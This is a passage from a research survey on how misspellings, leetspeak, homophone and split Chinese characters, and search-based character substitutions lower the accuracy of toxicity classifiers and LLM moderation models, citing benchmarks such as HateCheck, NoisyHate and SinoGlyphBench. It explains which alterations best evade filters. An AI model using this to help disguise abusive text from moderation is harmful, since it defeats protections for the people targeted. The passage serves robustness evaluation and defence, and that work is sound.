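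Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, later tested newer systems on 240 offensive tweets with altered spacing. The results depended mostly on how each system processed the text before classifying it. A BERT classifier that first split joined words apart gained 6 percentage points of accuracy. MIDAS, a combination of three older kinds of neural network, fell from 66% to zero when the tweets had no spaces. Perspective, which they counted as flagging a tweet at a score of 0.5 or more, fell from 68% to 34%, but it lost only 2 points when the program put a space after every character.

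They also tested VIPER, a program that replaces randomly chosen characters with look-alikes. It lowered the systems' scores by 37 points on average, but most of the loss disappeared when the researchers first converted the look-alikes back to standard characters.

### Test sentences written for the purpose

Instead of altering existing texts, researchers can write short sentences that each test one thing. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) does this for 29 features of hateful and harmless language, with 3,728 sentences in all. The researchers wrote most of them as templates, such as "I haet [group]", and a program filled in the names of seven groups. Five of the features are spelling changes. In the published examples, these change only one word or word boundary per sentence, so the tests are much closer to ordinary misspelling than those of Gröndahl and colleagues.

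All the misspelled sentences are hateful, so accuracy is the same as recall. The researchers tested two BERT models, one trained on about 25,000 tweets and the other on about 100,000, and two commercial services, Perspective in December 2020 and Two Hat's SiftNinja in January 2021. For Perspective, they used the score for attacks on identity, with a threshold of 0.5. For comparison, the first row of the table shows results for correctly spelled statements such as "I hate [group]".

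| Percentage of hateful sentences caught | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal spelling, strong dislike | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Swapped letters | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 | 11.3 |
| Missing letters | 59.3 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 0.0 |
| Missing spaces | 68.1 | 51.1 | 80.1 | 13.5 |
| Added spaces | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| Leetspeak | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |

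Perspective missed about one sentence in 70 in the first row, one in nine with swapped letters and nearly one in three with leetspeak. The BERT models did worse throughout. Added spaces hurt them most, probably because "s t u p i d" splits into six single letters that mean little on their own. The BERT model trained on four times as many tweets did worse than the other on every spelling test.

SiftNinja caught a larger share of sentences with added spaces than of correctly spelled ones, but it missed nearly all of both, so its results provide almost no evidence about how misspellings affect detection.

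For the other three classifiers, the comparison with normal spelling is only approximate. The misspelled sentences are not altered copies of those in the first row, so they may be harder to classify for other reasons. For example, Perspective caught only 66.0% of correctly spelled sentences built around a slur. If some of the misspelled sentences contain slurs, part of the gap is unrelated to spelling. Testing the same sentences with and without misspellings would have avoided this problem.

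Readability is less of a concern here than in the other experiments. Röttger and colleagues had five trained annotators label every sentence without seeing the researchers' own label. For 99.4% of the sentences, at least four of the five agreed with the researchers. The annotators could also mark sentences as unrealistic, but only 23 sentences received such a mark, each from a single annotator.

For *Multilingual HateCheck*, Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) had native speakers write similar tests in ten other languages. The researchers trained a multilingual transformer on hate speech in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese and tested it in all ten. Its recall on leetspeak ranged from 71.6% in Polish to 95.2% in French, and its recall on added spaces ranged from 58.0% in Polish to 89.7% in Hindi. They conclude that the model generally did worse on changed spelling than on threats or explicit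 dehumanisation.

However, the model often caught a larger share of the misspelled sentences than of plain statements of hatred. In Dutch, it caught 94.7% of sentences in leetspeak but only 80.0% of plain statements of strong dislike. Leetspeak can't have made the hatred easier to detect, so the two sets of sentences must differ in some other way.

In Hindi, the model caught 87.9% of hateful sentences with swapped letters, but it also labelled 60% of positive statements about the same groups as hateful. A classifier that flags almost anything that mentions a minority will flag misspelled hatred too. All the misspelled sentences in both suites are hateful, so the spelling tests alone can't show whether a classifier is robust to misspellings or simply flags too much.

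The largest drops for Arabic and Mandarin came from changing the script. The model caught 82.9% of Arabic sentences with repeated characters but only 60.9% of those in Arabizi, which writes Arabic in Latin letters and digits. It caught 89.3% of Mandarin sentences with characters replaced by others that sound the same, but 76.5% of those in pinyin, which writes Mandarin in Latin letters. Röttger and colleagues warn against comparing languages closely, because the sentences are not literal translations of one another and some tests exist in only one language.

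### Alterations found by search

A search algorithm generally estimates which words or characters contribute most to a particular classifier's harm score, tries altering them, keeps the changes that lower the score, and stops when the label changes. TextBugger, a system that Li and colleagues published in 2019, is an early example. Rusert and colleagues say it showed that both misspellings and replacement words can get past text classifiers, but they argue that a spell checker would undo most of the misspellings.

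Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, compared replacing characters at random with using a search to choose them. They trained a classifier on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and counted how many characters a program had to replace before the classifier no longer rated a toxic comment as toxic. Random replacement took 56.0 characters on average, while the most thorough search took 3.2. A few comments that consist mostly of repeated swear words raise both averages, because the program has to alter every copy. In the other 85% of comments, random replacement took about 25 characters and the best search took fewer than two. A classifier could therefore withstand many random changes and still fail when a search chooses one or two characters to replace.

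The search was slow and needed access to the inner workings of the classifier, which outsiders don't have for a commercial service. Gil and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the search. This network was 19 to 39 times faster than searches of similar quality. To test whether changes that worked on their own classifier also worked on Perspective, they altered 136 toxic comments until their classifier scored each one below 0.5, then submitted the altered comments to Perspective.

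With an average of five characters replaced per comment, the mean Perspective score fell from 0.90 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments lost the label "toxic". The researchers counted a comment as toxic above 0.7, as non-toxic below 0.3 and as uncertain in between. The 42% therefore includes comments that became uncertain, although it is often quoted as the share that Perspective misclassified. A site that sent every comment scoring above 0.5 to a moderator would have missed fewer than 42% of them. But some scores fell a long way; that of one mild complaint about the quality of an article went from 0.93 to 0.22.

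Their check of readability was better than most. They showed 150 sentences to five annotators, who rated 89.8% of the original toxic sentences as toxic and 87.6% of the altered ones. No annotator saw both versions of a sentence, so nobody could use the original to decipher the altered one. The altered sentences came from a less efficient version of the program than the one used on Perspective. This version needed more replacements per sentence, so the texts that Perspective received were probably at least as readable. However, an annotator can recognise a sentence as toxic from its general tone without being able to decipher the altered word, and the check doesn't rule this out.

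Rusert and colleagues used a program that replaced whole words in a tweet. It removed each word in turn to see how much the classifier's score fell, then replaced the words whose removal lowered it most with either misspellings or similar words. To find replacements that classifiers might miss, the researchers collected 13 million deleted tweets, removed those that existing classifiers flagged as offensive, and used the remaining 8.5 million to work out which words people use in similar ways. The closest match to "despicable" was "dispicable".

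The program chose its replacements using one classifier, and the researchers then tested the altered tweets on others. On the same 240 offensive tweets as before, accuracy fell by 11 to 46 percentage points, depending on the version of the search and the pair of classifiers. With the most successful way of choosing words, Perspective's accuracy dropped from 68% to about 40%. When the researchers used the same classifier for both steps, accuracy fell almost to zero. A search is therefore most effective for someone who can submit many test messages to the filter itself, and an operator can make that harder by limiting how many scores a user can see.

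Some of this damage is due to changed meaning rather than spelling, and some may not be error. The researchers asked people to judge 50 altered tweets from a second, larger dataset. They rated 35 easy to read, 13 readable with some difficulty and two hard to read, compared with 37, 13 and zero for the originals, so the changes barely affected readability. But only 31 of the 50 kept their full meaning. In one tweet, the program replaced both words in a rude demand for silence, which left the tweet inoffensive. A classifier would be right to let such a tweet through, but the test counts this as a failure.

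### Recent tests of services and guard models

These searches and most of the rule-based tests date from 2018 to 2022, before operators began to use large language models for moderation. Even then, results went out of date quickly. Gröndahl and colleagues found that Perspective had already improved on the misspellings that had evaded it a year earlier. Operators need the same experiment on current guard models and moderation services, in English, with a score for each text before and after the change. Published results of this kind for named systems seem scarce.

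One comes from Singapore. The developers of *LionGuard 2* (2025), a moderation classifier for the languages spoken there, made five noisy copies of each text in a test set of Singlish, the local variety of English. The noise consisted of random misspellings, punctuation and changes between capitals and small letters. They compared their classifier with its predecessor and with OpenAI's moderation service:

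| F1 (out of 100) | Original | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 87.1 | 85.6 |
| LionGuard 1 | 58.4 | 64.2 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 64.0 | 52.2 |

The loss of 11.8 points shows that a widely used service was still sensitive to small changes in 2025. But Singlish mixes English with words from Malay, Tamil and several kinds of Chinese, and the service had trouble with it before anyone added noise. The loss might be smaller in standard English, where a misspelled word would have more familiar words around it. The developers also designed the noise and ran the comparison, in which their own classifier performed best.

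Noise can raise a classifier's scores as well as lower them, so LionGuard 1 may have improved even though noise does not make texts easier to classify. If noise raises the scores of harmful texts that were just below the threshold, recall rises and F1 may rise with it. A better threshold might have had the same effect without any noise. The lower F1 of OpenAI's service could reflect more missed harmful texts, more false positives or both, and the operator would need a different remedy in each case.

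Developers of safety classifiers for Polish have gone further. *PL-Guard* (2025) includes 900 Polish texts, 200 of them safe, each in an original and an altered version. A program made a random number of changes to each sentence, from 1 to 20, including keyboard typos, missing or changed accents, and errors like those text-recognition software makes on scanned pages. The average of 10.5 changes is mild in a long paragraph but severe in a short insult. The developers of the Polish classifier Baszta also tested theirs on altered text. A similar test in English, with safe texts included, would fill much of the gap.

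For English, the closest evidence on language models comes from David and colleagues, who tested probes for malicious requests to a chatbot rather than complete guard models. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) audited OpenAI's current moderation model and two competing services on a large scale, but it used altered images rather than altered text. It concludes that operators should not rely on such services as their only defence.

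Suppose a platform wants its classifier to act alone only when at least 95% of such decisions are correct, and to leave all other messages to people. It uses labelled examples to find the confidence level that meets this target and sets its threshold there. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) tested this procedure on two general-purpose models, Laya and Jev, which choose among whatever options a user describes. When the threshold was set using cleanly typed text, ordinary typing noise was enough to push the accuracy of automated decisions below the target. A single, deliberately chosen typo could change even a decision with a stated probability of 0.9999. Neither model is a moderation classifier, but a moderation team might use the same procedure, and would face the same problem if someone had tidied up its labelled examples.

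### From test scores to real messages

Generating the misspellings lets researchers control what changes in a text. They can compare leetspeak with typos on the same texts, or raise the noise from 5% to 15% and measure how much further the classifier's performance falls. The effect of misspelling is hard to isolate in messages collected from a real platform, because people who misspell may also differ in what they say, how long their messages are and whom they address.

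The same control means that the researchers also decide how much misspelling there is, so the test can't show how much a classifier loses in service. If a share s of harmful messages contains misspellings of the tested kind, and recall is r₀ on normal messages and r₁ on misspelled ones, then

overall loss of recall = s × (r₀ − r₁).

For the word-based network from 2018, r₀ was 0.76 and, on the assumptions made earlier, r₁ was about 0.19 with typos. If 2% of harmful messages contain such typos, the overall loss is about 0.01, which few operators would notice. If half of them do, the loss is about 0.29, and the filter misses more than half of all harmful messages. The value of s can only be measured with data from real platforms, and it may rise once a filter starts to block people.

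The formula also assumes that people write the kind of misspelling being tested, which is doubtful for many of these experiments. Few people swap two letters in every long word, and nobody drops 15% of their characters at random. A search can find a change that no person would think of, so it tests the worst case well but is a poor guide to the typical case.

Researchers have tried to make generated misspellings more natural. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, an audit of Twitch's filter, used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to make subtle changes to 50 hand-picked offensive fragments. The changes depend on what the model has learned about how people disguise words. Rusert and colleagues stayed closer to real use by taking replacements from deleted tweets. Their program accepted a word missing from the original vocabulary only if at least three different people had used it.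 People therefore do write these misspellings, although a program still chose where to put them.

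## Tests with misspellings that people wrote

People who misspell a word on purpose may want it to sound drawn out, look odd or carry a second meaning, and they nearly always want someone to read it. A search program just keeps whichever misspelling lowers a classifier's score. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "democRATs", which keeps every letter in place but uses capitals to turn a party's name into an insult. Other writers hyphenate "de-pres-sion", stretch "dirty" to "diiirty" or spell "republican" with a *k*. A typo generator would hardly ever produce "democRATs". Generators produce spellings such as "gabrage" for "garbage", or change "dumb" to a different word, "dub".

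If real misspellings differ this much from generated ones, tests with generated ones could understate or overstate a classifier's robustness. Real misspellings might be easier for a classifier because some of them were in its training data, or harder because people come up with variants that the rules don't produce.

### Collecting variants by sound

Le and colleagues built ANTHRO, a method that finds variants in text people have written. They assumed that a variant usually sounds like the original word, and started from Soundex, an old system for indexing surnames. Soundex keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits, giving similar sounds the same digit. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. "Stupid" and "stoopid" both become S313, but so does "stopped", so matching by sound is not enough to identify variants.

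ANTHRO therefore changes the code and adds a second condition. Its code treats digits and symbols as the letters they resemble, so "mor0ns" is grouped with "morons", and it can keep more than one letter from the start of the word. The second condition limits the number of single-character edits between the two spellings. The variants of a word *w* are then

G(w) = { v : S(v, k) = S(w, k) and Lev(v, w) ≤ d },

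where *v* is any word in the collection, S(v, k) is the sound code that keeps the first k + 1 characters, and Lev(v, w) is the number of edits. "Stoopid" is two edits from "stupid" and "stopped" is three, so d = 2 separates them. For most of their experiments the researchers set both k and d to 1, which is strict enough to exclude "stoopid" as well.

The method yielded more than 600,000 variants from 18.3 million texts in nine sources, including tweets, Wikipedia and Reddit comments, comments on news sites and search queries.

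To compare misspellings that people wrote with generated ones, they used ANTHRO and three generators to list as many variants of certain offensive words as possible. For five common words, they counted the variants that at least 50 different people had used in Reddit comments. For a list of more than 3,000 words, they counted the variants that appeared at least once in 34 million comments on news sites.

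| Method | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 266 of 323 (82.4%) | 16,000 of 29,000 (55.7%) |
| TextBugger | 126 of 244 (51.6%) | 11,000 of 152,000 (7.1%) |
| VIPER | 1 of 31 (3.2%) | 25 of 19,000 (0.13%) |
| DeepWordBug | 0 of 31 | 51 of 19,000 (0.27%) |

VIPER and DeepWordBug mostly substitute accented letters and look-alike characters, producing spellings that people almost never write. TextBugger does much better. It produced about two-thirds as many of the spellings found in the news comments as ANTHRO did, but also about 141,000 that no commenter had used.

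ANTHRO leads partly because it only lists spellings that someone has already written. More surprisingly, 44% of its variants did not appear in 34 million further comments. Many human spellings are evidently rare, so even a very large collection will miss a lot of them. The Reddit test is also easy to pass, since 50 people is a tiny fraction of those who wrote the roughly five billion comments.

The method also misses many ordinary typos. Someone typing in a hurry could easily write "gabrage" for "garbage", but ANTHRO would never group the two because their codes have different digits, 162 and 612. Hitting a neighbouring key often has the same effect because it changes a consonant. ANTHRO's collection therefore includes a larger share of the spellings people choose for their sound than of their accidental typos.

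### Do human variants fool classifiers more often?

Le and colleagues tested the variants on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on three datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. A search replaced words until the label changed. Depending on the dataset, TextBugger's misspellings changed BERT's label for 76% to 94% of the harmful texts it had classified correctly, and ANTHRO's did so for 71% to 82%. ANTHRO's were more effective on RoBERTa, at 78% to 93%, compared with 72% to 87% for TextBugger's. The researchers attribute this difference to capital letters, which their BERT model ignored. It treated "democRATs" and "democrats" as the same word, while RoBERTa treated them as different words.

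By raw success rate, the human variants were no more dangerous than good generated ones. They differed more when the researchers added a spelling corrector after two other clean-up steps, which dealt with accents and look-alike characters. The corrector lowered TextBugger's average success rate by 14.7 percentage points and ANTHRO's by only 7.5. It relied on common and randomly generated misspellings, which are more like TextBugger's output than the spellings people invent.

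People also found the human-written variants easier to understand. The researchers showed crowd workers and professional annotators an original text and two altered versions, one from each method, and asked which version kept the meaning better and which a person was more likely to have written. They preferred ANTHRO's versions on both questions. Annotators accepted "stuupid" as a genuine typo but not "sutpid", and "ign0rant" but not "ignorajt". Some said they relied on what they had seen on Reddit or YouTube, so their answers partly reflect how familiar a spelling was. Both versions of every text had fooled BERT, so the less readable misspellings were no more effective.

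The researchers then submitted 200 toxic comments to Perspective and reported a precision of 0.95 with normal spelling. This fell to 0.90 when they replaced a quarter of the words in each comment, chosen at random, with variant spellings that people wrote, and to 0.82 when they replaced half. Since every comment was toxic, the figure appears to be recall, the share of toxic comments that Perspective caught. A search that could choose both the words and their spellings, using ANTHRO and TextBugger together, reduced it to 0.12. The gap between 0.82 and 0.12 suggests that the choice of words matters a great deal, even when many of the spellings come from people.

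### NoisyHate

Le and Lee, who helped develop ANTHRO, later built NoisyHate with Ye. This public dataset contains toxic sentences, each in its original form and with one word replaced by a misspelling that a person wrote, so a classifier's results on the two versions can be compared.

The sentences come from about two million comments that Jigsaw had released with toxicity labels. People had posted them on Civil Comments, a former commenting platform for news sites. According to the dataset's Hugging Face page, *toxic-detection-testset*, Ye and colleagues removed duplicates, links, numbers and special characters, along with any sentence that contained non-standard English words. About 132,000 comments remained. They then used a proxy model, a stand-in for the classifiers they wanted to test, to choose one key word in each sentence. They replaced that word with a spelling from CrypText, a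 searchable database of human-written variants that grew out of the work on ANTHRO.

The variants include dropped letters, special characters and repeated letters, as well as the two types with mixed capitals. One published pair is "this is pretty much exactly how i feel damn" and the same sentence with "damn" written as "daaammnn".

Five crowd workers from North America with good records on the platform judged each pair, and a timer kept them on it for at least five seconds. Before rating the altered sentence, a worker had to click on the changed word. This attention check reduced the set from 2,120 sentences to 1,707, of which 1,339 (63% of the original number) passed the quality ratings. If some workers failed the check because a change was hard to spot, the set may have lost some of its subtlest variants.

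With a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 81.4% of the original sentences and 67.2% of the altered ones, a difference of about 190 sentences. BERT caught only 55.7% of the altered sentences.

These figures come from the 2023 version of the paper and cover models from about 2022, not current guard models. Ye and colleagues published a revised version in 2025 that focuses more on how the variants were collected and on converting them back to normal spelling.

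Perspective's loss of 14.2 points is slightly larger than the 13 points it lost when Le and colleagues replaced a random half of the words in each comment. Changing one well-chosen word in NoisyHate's sentences, which average about 12 words, therefore reduced its performance about as much as changing half of the words at random. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different comments.

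NoisyHate could overstate or understate the loss in real use. The proxy model chose words that mattered to a classifier, which may not be the words a person would disguise. If it relied on the same words as Perspective, the test would be harsher than real use, where some writers disguise only a word that contributes little to the score. But a real writer may also alter several words, and NoisyHate changes only one.

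People wrote the misspellings in NoisyHate, but nobody wrote its sentences in their altered form. The researchers also excluded sentences with non-standard words, so each misspelling appears in a sentence that is otherwise spelled correctly. This gives the classifier better context than it would often have in a comment full of slang and typos.

The original sentences may also have been unusually easy for Perspective. The comments and labels came from Jigsaw, which runs Perspective and may have used the same comments to train it. A model trained on the original sentences but not the altered ones would show a larger gap between the two than it would on new comments.

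Some of the missed sentences are also very mild. Seven in ten of Jigsaw's raters apparently considered the sentence ending in "damn" toxic, although it expresses a feeling, insults nobody and contains nothing else offensive. A classifier that can't interpret "daaammnn" fails the test on this sentence, but few moderators would mind.

### Which word people choose to disguise

ANTHRO and NoisyHate take their spellings from people and use a program to place them in the text. Aggarwal and Zesch (2022), in *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, instead asked people which words they would disguise and used a program to change the spelling. They argued that altering every word, as some earlier tests did, overstates the detection systems' vulnerability because it makes a message hard to read, and that altering a random word understates it.

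Three graduates who used social media read 100 hateful tweets and imagined trying to get each one past a filter. They chose and ranked three words per tweet. A word got 0.5 points for each annotator who ranked it first, 0.33 for each who ranked it second and 0.17 for each who ranked it third. The annotators agreed fairly well on both the words and their order (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

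The researchers turned the scores into a dictionary, and a program altered only the highest-scoring word in each test tweet. They compared this with other ways of choosing a word, using 12 kinds of spelling change and a range of classifiers, from logistic regression to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The table gives the average fall in F1 on hateful tweets as a percentage of the original F1, so a 13% fall from 0.50 would leave an F1 of about 0.44.

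| What the program altered | Fall in F1 |
|---|---|
| Every word of more than three letters | 16% |
| The word people would disguise | 13% |
| The word that mattered most to one of the classifiers | 13% |
| A word from general lists of hateful terms | 11% |
| A random noun, verb, adjective or adverb | 5% |
| Any random word | 3% |

The annotators had no access to a classifier, yet their choices did as much damage as those based on a classifier's internal workings, and about four times as much as random choices. People seem to know quite well which word a filter is likely to react to. This makes the proxy model in NoisyHate look more reasonable, although the word rankings of the two dictionaries in this study correlated only moderately (0.42).

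The difference between 13% and 11% is too small to mean much, because the test portion had only about 150 hateful tweets. The collection is the same as tweet set A in the 2018 experiment by Gröndahl and colleagues. The researchers used the annotators' dictionary only on this collection, which is also where the 100 annotated tweets came from. The dictionary might do less well on a forum with different targets and vocabulary.

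Even altering every longer word reduced performance by only 16% on average, whereas some of the word-based models in the 2018 experiment lost nearly all of theirs. Most of the newer classifiers represented words as sequences of characters and had learned these representations from 400 million tweets, which probably contained many misspellings. The average also includes changes that had hardly any effect.

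The losses for each kind of change varied across four datasets, three of them mostly or entirely from Twitter and one from the social network Gab:

| Change to the word | Fall in F1, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Hyphens between the letters | 13–25% |
| Spaces between the letters | 10–21% |
| Phonetic alphabet | 13–14% |
| Underscores between the letters | 12–14% |
| A letter replaced by an asterisk | 12–14% |
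| Accents added | 11–14% |
| Vowels dropped | 10–14% |
| Two letters swapped | 9–13% |
| One letter dropped | 9–13% |
| Leetspeak | 6–12% |
| Mathematical symbols for letters | 3–7% |
| Alternating capitals | 1–4% |

These averages include the runs that altered every longer word, so they overstate the effect of changing just one. The ranking of the changes is more informative. Adding characters between letters generally did more damage than removing letters, although on one dataset, adding spaces did no more damage than dropping vowels. Capitals hardly mattered because most of the classifiers converted everything to lower case first. Le and colleagues found the opposite with RoBERTa, so whether "democRATs" gets past a filter may depend on whether the text is converted to lower case first.

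Aggarwal and Zesch chose the 12 changes themselves, and some are unlikely in practice. They admit that few people outside linguistics would write an insult in the phonetic alphabet. Their annotators also only imagined that they wanted to spread hate. Someone who regularly spreads hate gets feedback from the filter and may learn to choose differently.

### Harmless messages and new spellings

NoisyHate contains only toxic sentences, so it can't show whether a classifier also flags harmless misspellings such as "sooo happy". The spelling tests in HateCheck and the 200 comments that Le and colleagues submitted to Perspective have the same limitation. Aggarwal and Zesch report their averages across classifiers as F1 scores, which don't show false positives separately.

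Researchers could fill this gap without collecting much new data. Most of the text ANTHRO takes its variants from is not abusive, and it includes harmless spellings such as "Hi-Larious". Researchers could put variants like these into harmless comments and add those comments to NoisyHate. The share of them that a classifier flags would be its false positive rate on unusual spelling.

Human variants also go out of date. Civil Comments closed in 2017, and most of ANTHRO's public sources are from 2019 or earlier. Writers trying to avoid a filter have a reason to drop a spelling once the filter recognises it, so an old collection may contain few of the spellings that filters miss today. Developers may also include a published collection in the training data of later models. A model could then do well on NoisyHate because it has seen those spellings, and still miss new ones. Le and colleagues kept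 their full dictionary private to avoid helping people evade filters, which also makes the dictionary less likely to end up in training data.

A test for current systems would need recent messages that their writers misspelled, along with harmless messages from the same sources. Public datasets of this kind seem rare in English, although researchers have collected Chinese posts in which writers replaced characters with others that sound alike.

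## Paired tests of language models on Chinese, Korean and Bangla

Writers of Chinese, Korean and Bangla can change the form of a word in ways that a 26-letter alphabet doesn't allow. Several recent tests of language models as moderation classifiers use these languages, and most are paired tests.

### What the writing systems allow

A Chinese character usually stands for one syllable and has its own meaning. Mandarin has far fewer syllables than characters, so a writer can usually replace a character with another that sounds the same or nearly the same. The reader hears the intended word, though the written characters mean something else. *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a comment whose characters mean "this building is sheltered from the wind" but sound like "this idiot has gone crazy". Digits and Latin letters can also stand for sounds.

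Many Chinese characters are made of parts that are also characters. For example, 加 ("add") combines 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"), so a reader can mistake 力口 for a wide 加. The Japanese letters カロ look almost the same. In both cases, the computer receives two codes instead of one. The codes for カロ also come from another script, like the code for a Cyrillic *o* in an English word.

Korean writing groups the letters of each syllable into a square block. For example, 한 contains ㅎ, ㅏ and ㄴ. Writers can change a letter inside a block, replace the whole block with a similar-looking one, or change the order of the blocks. Korean readers can still understand 외국여행 ("travel abroad") when it is written as 외여국행, much as English readers can understand "idoit".

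Bangla has about 250 million speakers and its own script, but people also write it online in Latin letters or mix it with English, Hindi or Urdu, usually without trying to hide anything. Romanised Bangla has no standard spelling and loses distinctions that the Bangla script makes. Long and short vowels look the same, and several consonants all become *s*. For a classifier trained on Bangla script, a romanised message is a far bigger change than a typo.

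### Chinese sound-alikes

Guo and colleagues collected 500 real comments containing sound-alikes from the Chinese social network RedNote for a dataset called PCR-ToxiCN. In half of the comments, the sound-alikes disguise something offensive, and in the rest they are harmless, mostly wordplay or typing slips. The dataset can therefore show how often a model flags harmless unusual spelling, which NoisyHate can't do for English.

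| Model | Offensive comments caught (of 250) | Harmless comments flagged (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 109 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 118 | 16 |
| o3-mini | 136 | 19 |
| QwQ-32B | 143 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 146 | 38 |

The models that caught more offensive comments also flagged more harmless ones, so they may differ partly in how readily they flag text, not only in how well they interpret it. All the models tested date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

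Replacing a character with another Chinese character was the hardest change to detect. On these comments Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 0.57, compared with 0.89 when writers used Latin letters. A likely reason is that Latin letters in a Chinese sentence look odd, while the sentence about the building looks normal. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced the number of offensive comments it detected from 109 to 93. Its reasoning described the sentence about the building as a general description with no insult.

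PCR-ToxiCN is not a paired test because its comments have no version with the original characters, so nobody can tell how many of the missed comments the models would have caught in normal spelling. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) had made that comparison a year earlier in *ToxiCloakCN*, using generated changes. They replaced 30% of the characters in 4,582 sentences, half of them offensive, with sound-alikes from a dictionary. In another version, they replaced key words with emoji. The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for offensive and inoffensive texts.

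| Model | Original | Sound-alikes | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions in Chinese | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.754 |
| GPT-4o, instructions in English | 0.764 | 0.709 | 0.621 |
| Qwen1.5, instructions in Chinese | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.640 |
| BERT classifier | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.615 |

Emoji lowered GPT-4o's score by 4 points with Chinese instructions and by 14 with English ones, so the wording of the instructions can matter more than the kind of change. Xiao and colleagues also tested a list of offensive words, whose score fell from 0.300 to 0.003. They must have calculated that score differently, because a list that flagged nothing would have a macro F1 of about 0.33 on a balanced set. Still, a steep drop is expected with exact matching.

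These losses may understate the effect of the sound-alike characters people use. The dictionary contains characters with the same pronunciation apart from tone, but Guo and colleagues report that people more often use characters that sound only roughly alike.

Adding pinyin, the standard way of writing Mandarin in Latin letters, seems to help a capable model with disguised text but make it less accurate on normal text. Sound-alikes have the same or similar pinyin, so it might help a model find the intended word. Guo and colleagues found that pinyin helped GPT-4o, which caught 125 offensive comments instead of 109, though it also flagged nine harmless ones instead of six. Xiao and colleagues concluded that pinyin made every model worse, but in their results it slightly raised GPT-4o's score on altered sentences, from 0.727 to 0.741 with Chinese instructions. It lowered GPT-4o's score on the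 original sentences and did not help the smaller open models.

### Split characters and look-alikes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SinoGlyphBench*, changed how characters look instead of how they sound. They took 980 Chinese texts from three earlier collections, including PCR-ToxiCN, and labelled each one hostile, abusive, benign or context-dependent. Hostile texts attack a social group, abusive texts attack an individual or nobody in particular, and context-dependent texts are ones nobody can judge without more information. Hostile and abusive texts count as harmful, so a false negative is one that a model labels benign or context-dependent, or gives no usable label.

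The researchers altered the texts by splitting characters into their parts or replacing them with look-alikes from other scripts. They marked the key words in each text, such as the insult, and altered those words, the background or both. In a stricter set of 157 texts, the key words and the background contain equal numbers of characters that can be altered, so a difference between the effects of altering each can't be due simply to the number of changes.

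Twelve models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled the texts, and ten of them also received the texts as images. This produced 176,916 paired evaluations, each comparing a model's label for an altered text with its label for the original under the same conditions. Each text appears about 180 times on average, so the evaluations are far from independent, and the researchers allowed for this when calculating margins of error.

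Overall, the false negative rate rose by 6.1 percentage points (95% interval 4.9 to 7.3) and the false positive rate by 4.7 (3.4 to 6.1), while accuracy fell by 5.0 (4.0 to 5.9).

| Altered part | Fall in accuracy | Correct decisions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 2.1 points | 81.6% |
| Key words only | 4.4 points | 77.3% |
| Both | 8.5 points | 68.3% |
| All evaluations | 5.0 points | 75.7% |

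Altering the whole text raised the false negative rate by 12.5 points, about twice the combined increase from altering the key words alone and the background alone. Those two increases add up to about 6 points, because the three conditions have the same number of evaluations and the overall average is 6.1. A model can apparently use the surrounding text to work out an altered insult, but has much more trouble when that text is altered too.

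The false positive rate rose by similar amounts whichever part of the text the researchers altered: 5.1 points for key words, 4.8 for background and, by the same arithmetic, about 4 for both. Unusual characters seem to make models slightly more likely to label a text harmful, wherever in the text they appear. The share of benign texts labelled correctly fell from 89.4% to 78.3%. About half of this drop came from texts that the models now labelled harmful, and nearly all the rest from texts they labelled context-dependent.

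Two annotators looked at 572 altered characters and named the original in 99.13% of their 1,144 answers. They scored 100% on look-alikes from other scripts and 99.08% on split characters. These percentages average 99.13% only if about 30 of the 572 were look-alikes, so this check provides little evidence about look-alikes, which the models handled worse than split characters. In a separate comparison of 200 pairs, however, annotators preferred the look-alike version in 148 cases and the split version in 20.

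Annotators also saw the forms one at a time, so they knew that all the parts belonged to one character. In a whole sentence of split characters, a reader has to work out where each character ends, so reading is probably slower than one would expect from the 99%.

The labels are less certain than the characters, because two annotators agreed on the four labels with a kappa of only 0.333 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) before the researchers settled the annotators' differences. The original texts can also be hard to read, since those from PCR-ToxiCN already contain sound-alikes. Both problems may help explain why the models labelled only about half of the originals correctly.

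### Lost and gained decisions

The models lost 24.3% of the decisions they had made correctly on the originals, but accuracy fell by only 5 points. The reason is that other decisions became correct. Scaled to 100 texts, the results look like this:

| | Correct on altered text | Wrong on altered text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on original | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| Wrong on original | 7 | 43 | 50 |
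| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Accuracy compares the two totals, 50 and 45. The share of correct decisions kept uses only the top row, where 38 of 50 remain. If a is the accuracy on the originals, r the share of correct decisions kept and g the share of wrong decisions that become correct, then

fall in accuracy = a(1 − r) − (1 − a)g.

With a = 0.50, r = 0.76 and g = 0.14, this gives 0.12 − 0.07 = 0.05.

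The seven gains don't mean that altered text is easier to judge, because a model undecided between two labels may switch either way when the characters change. Some gains also come from texts whose correct label is "context-dependent". The models labelled 5.9% of these correctly in their original form and 10.1% after alteration, probably because they chose that label more often when they couldn't read a text.

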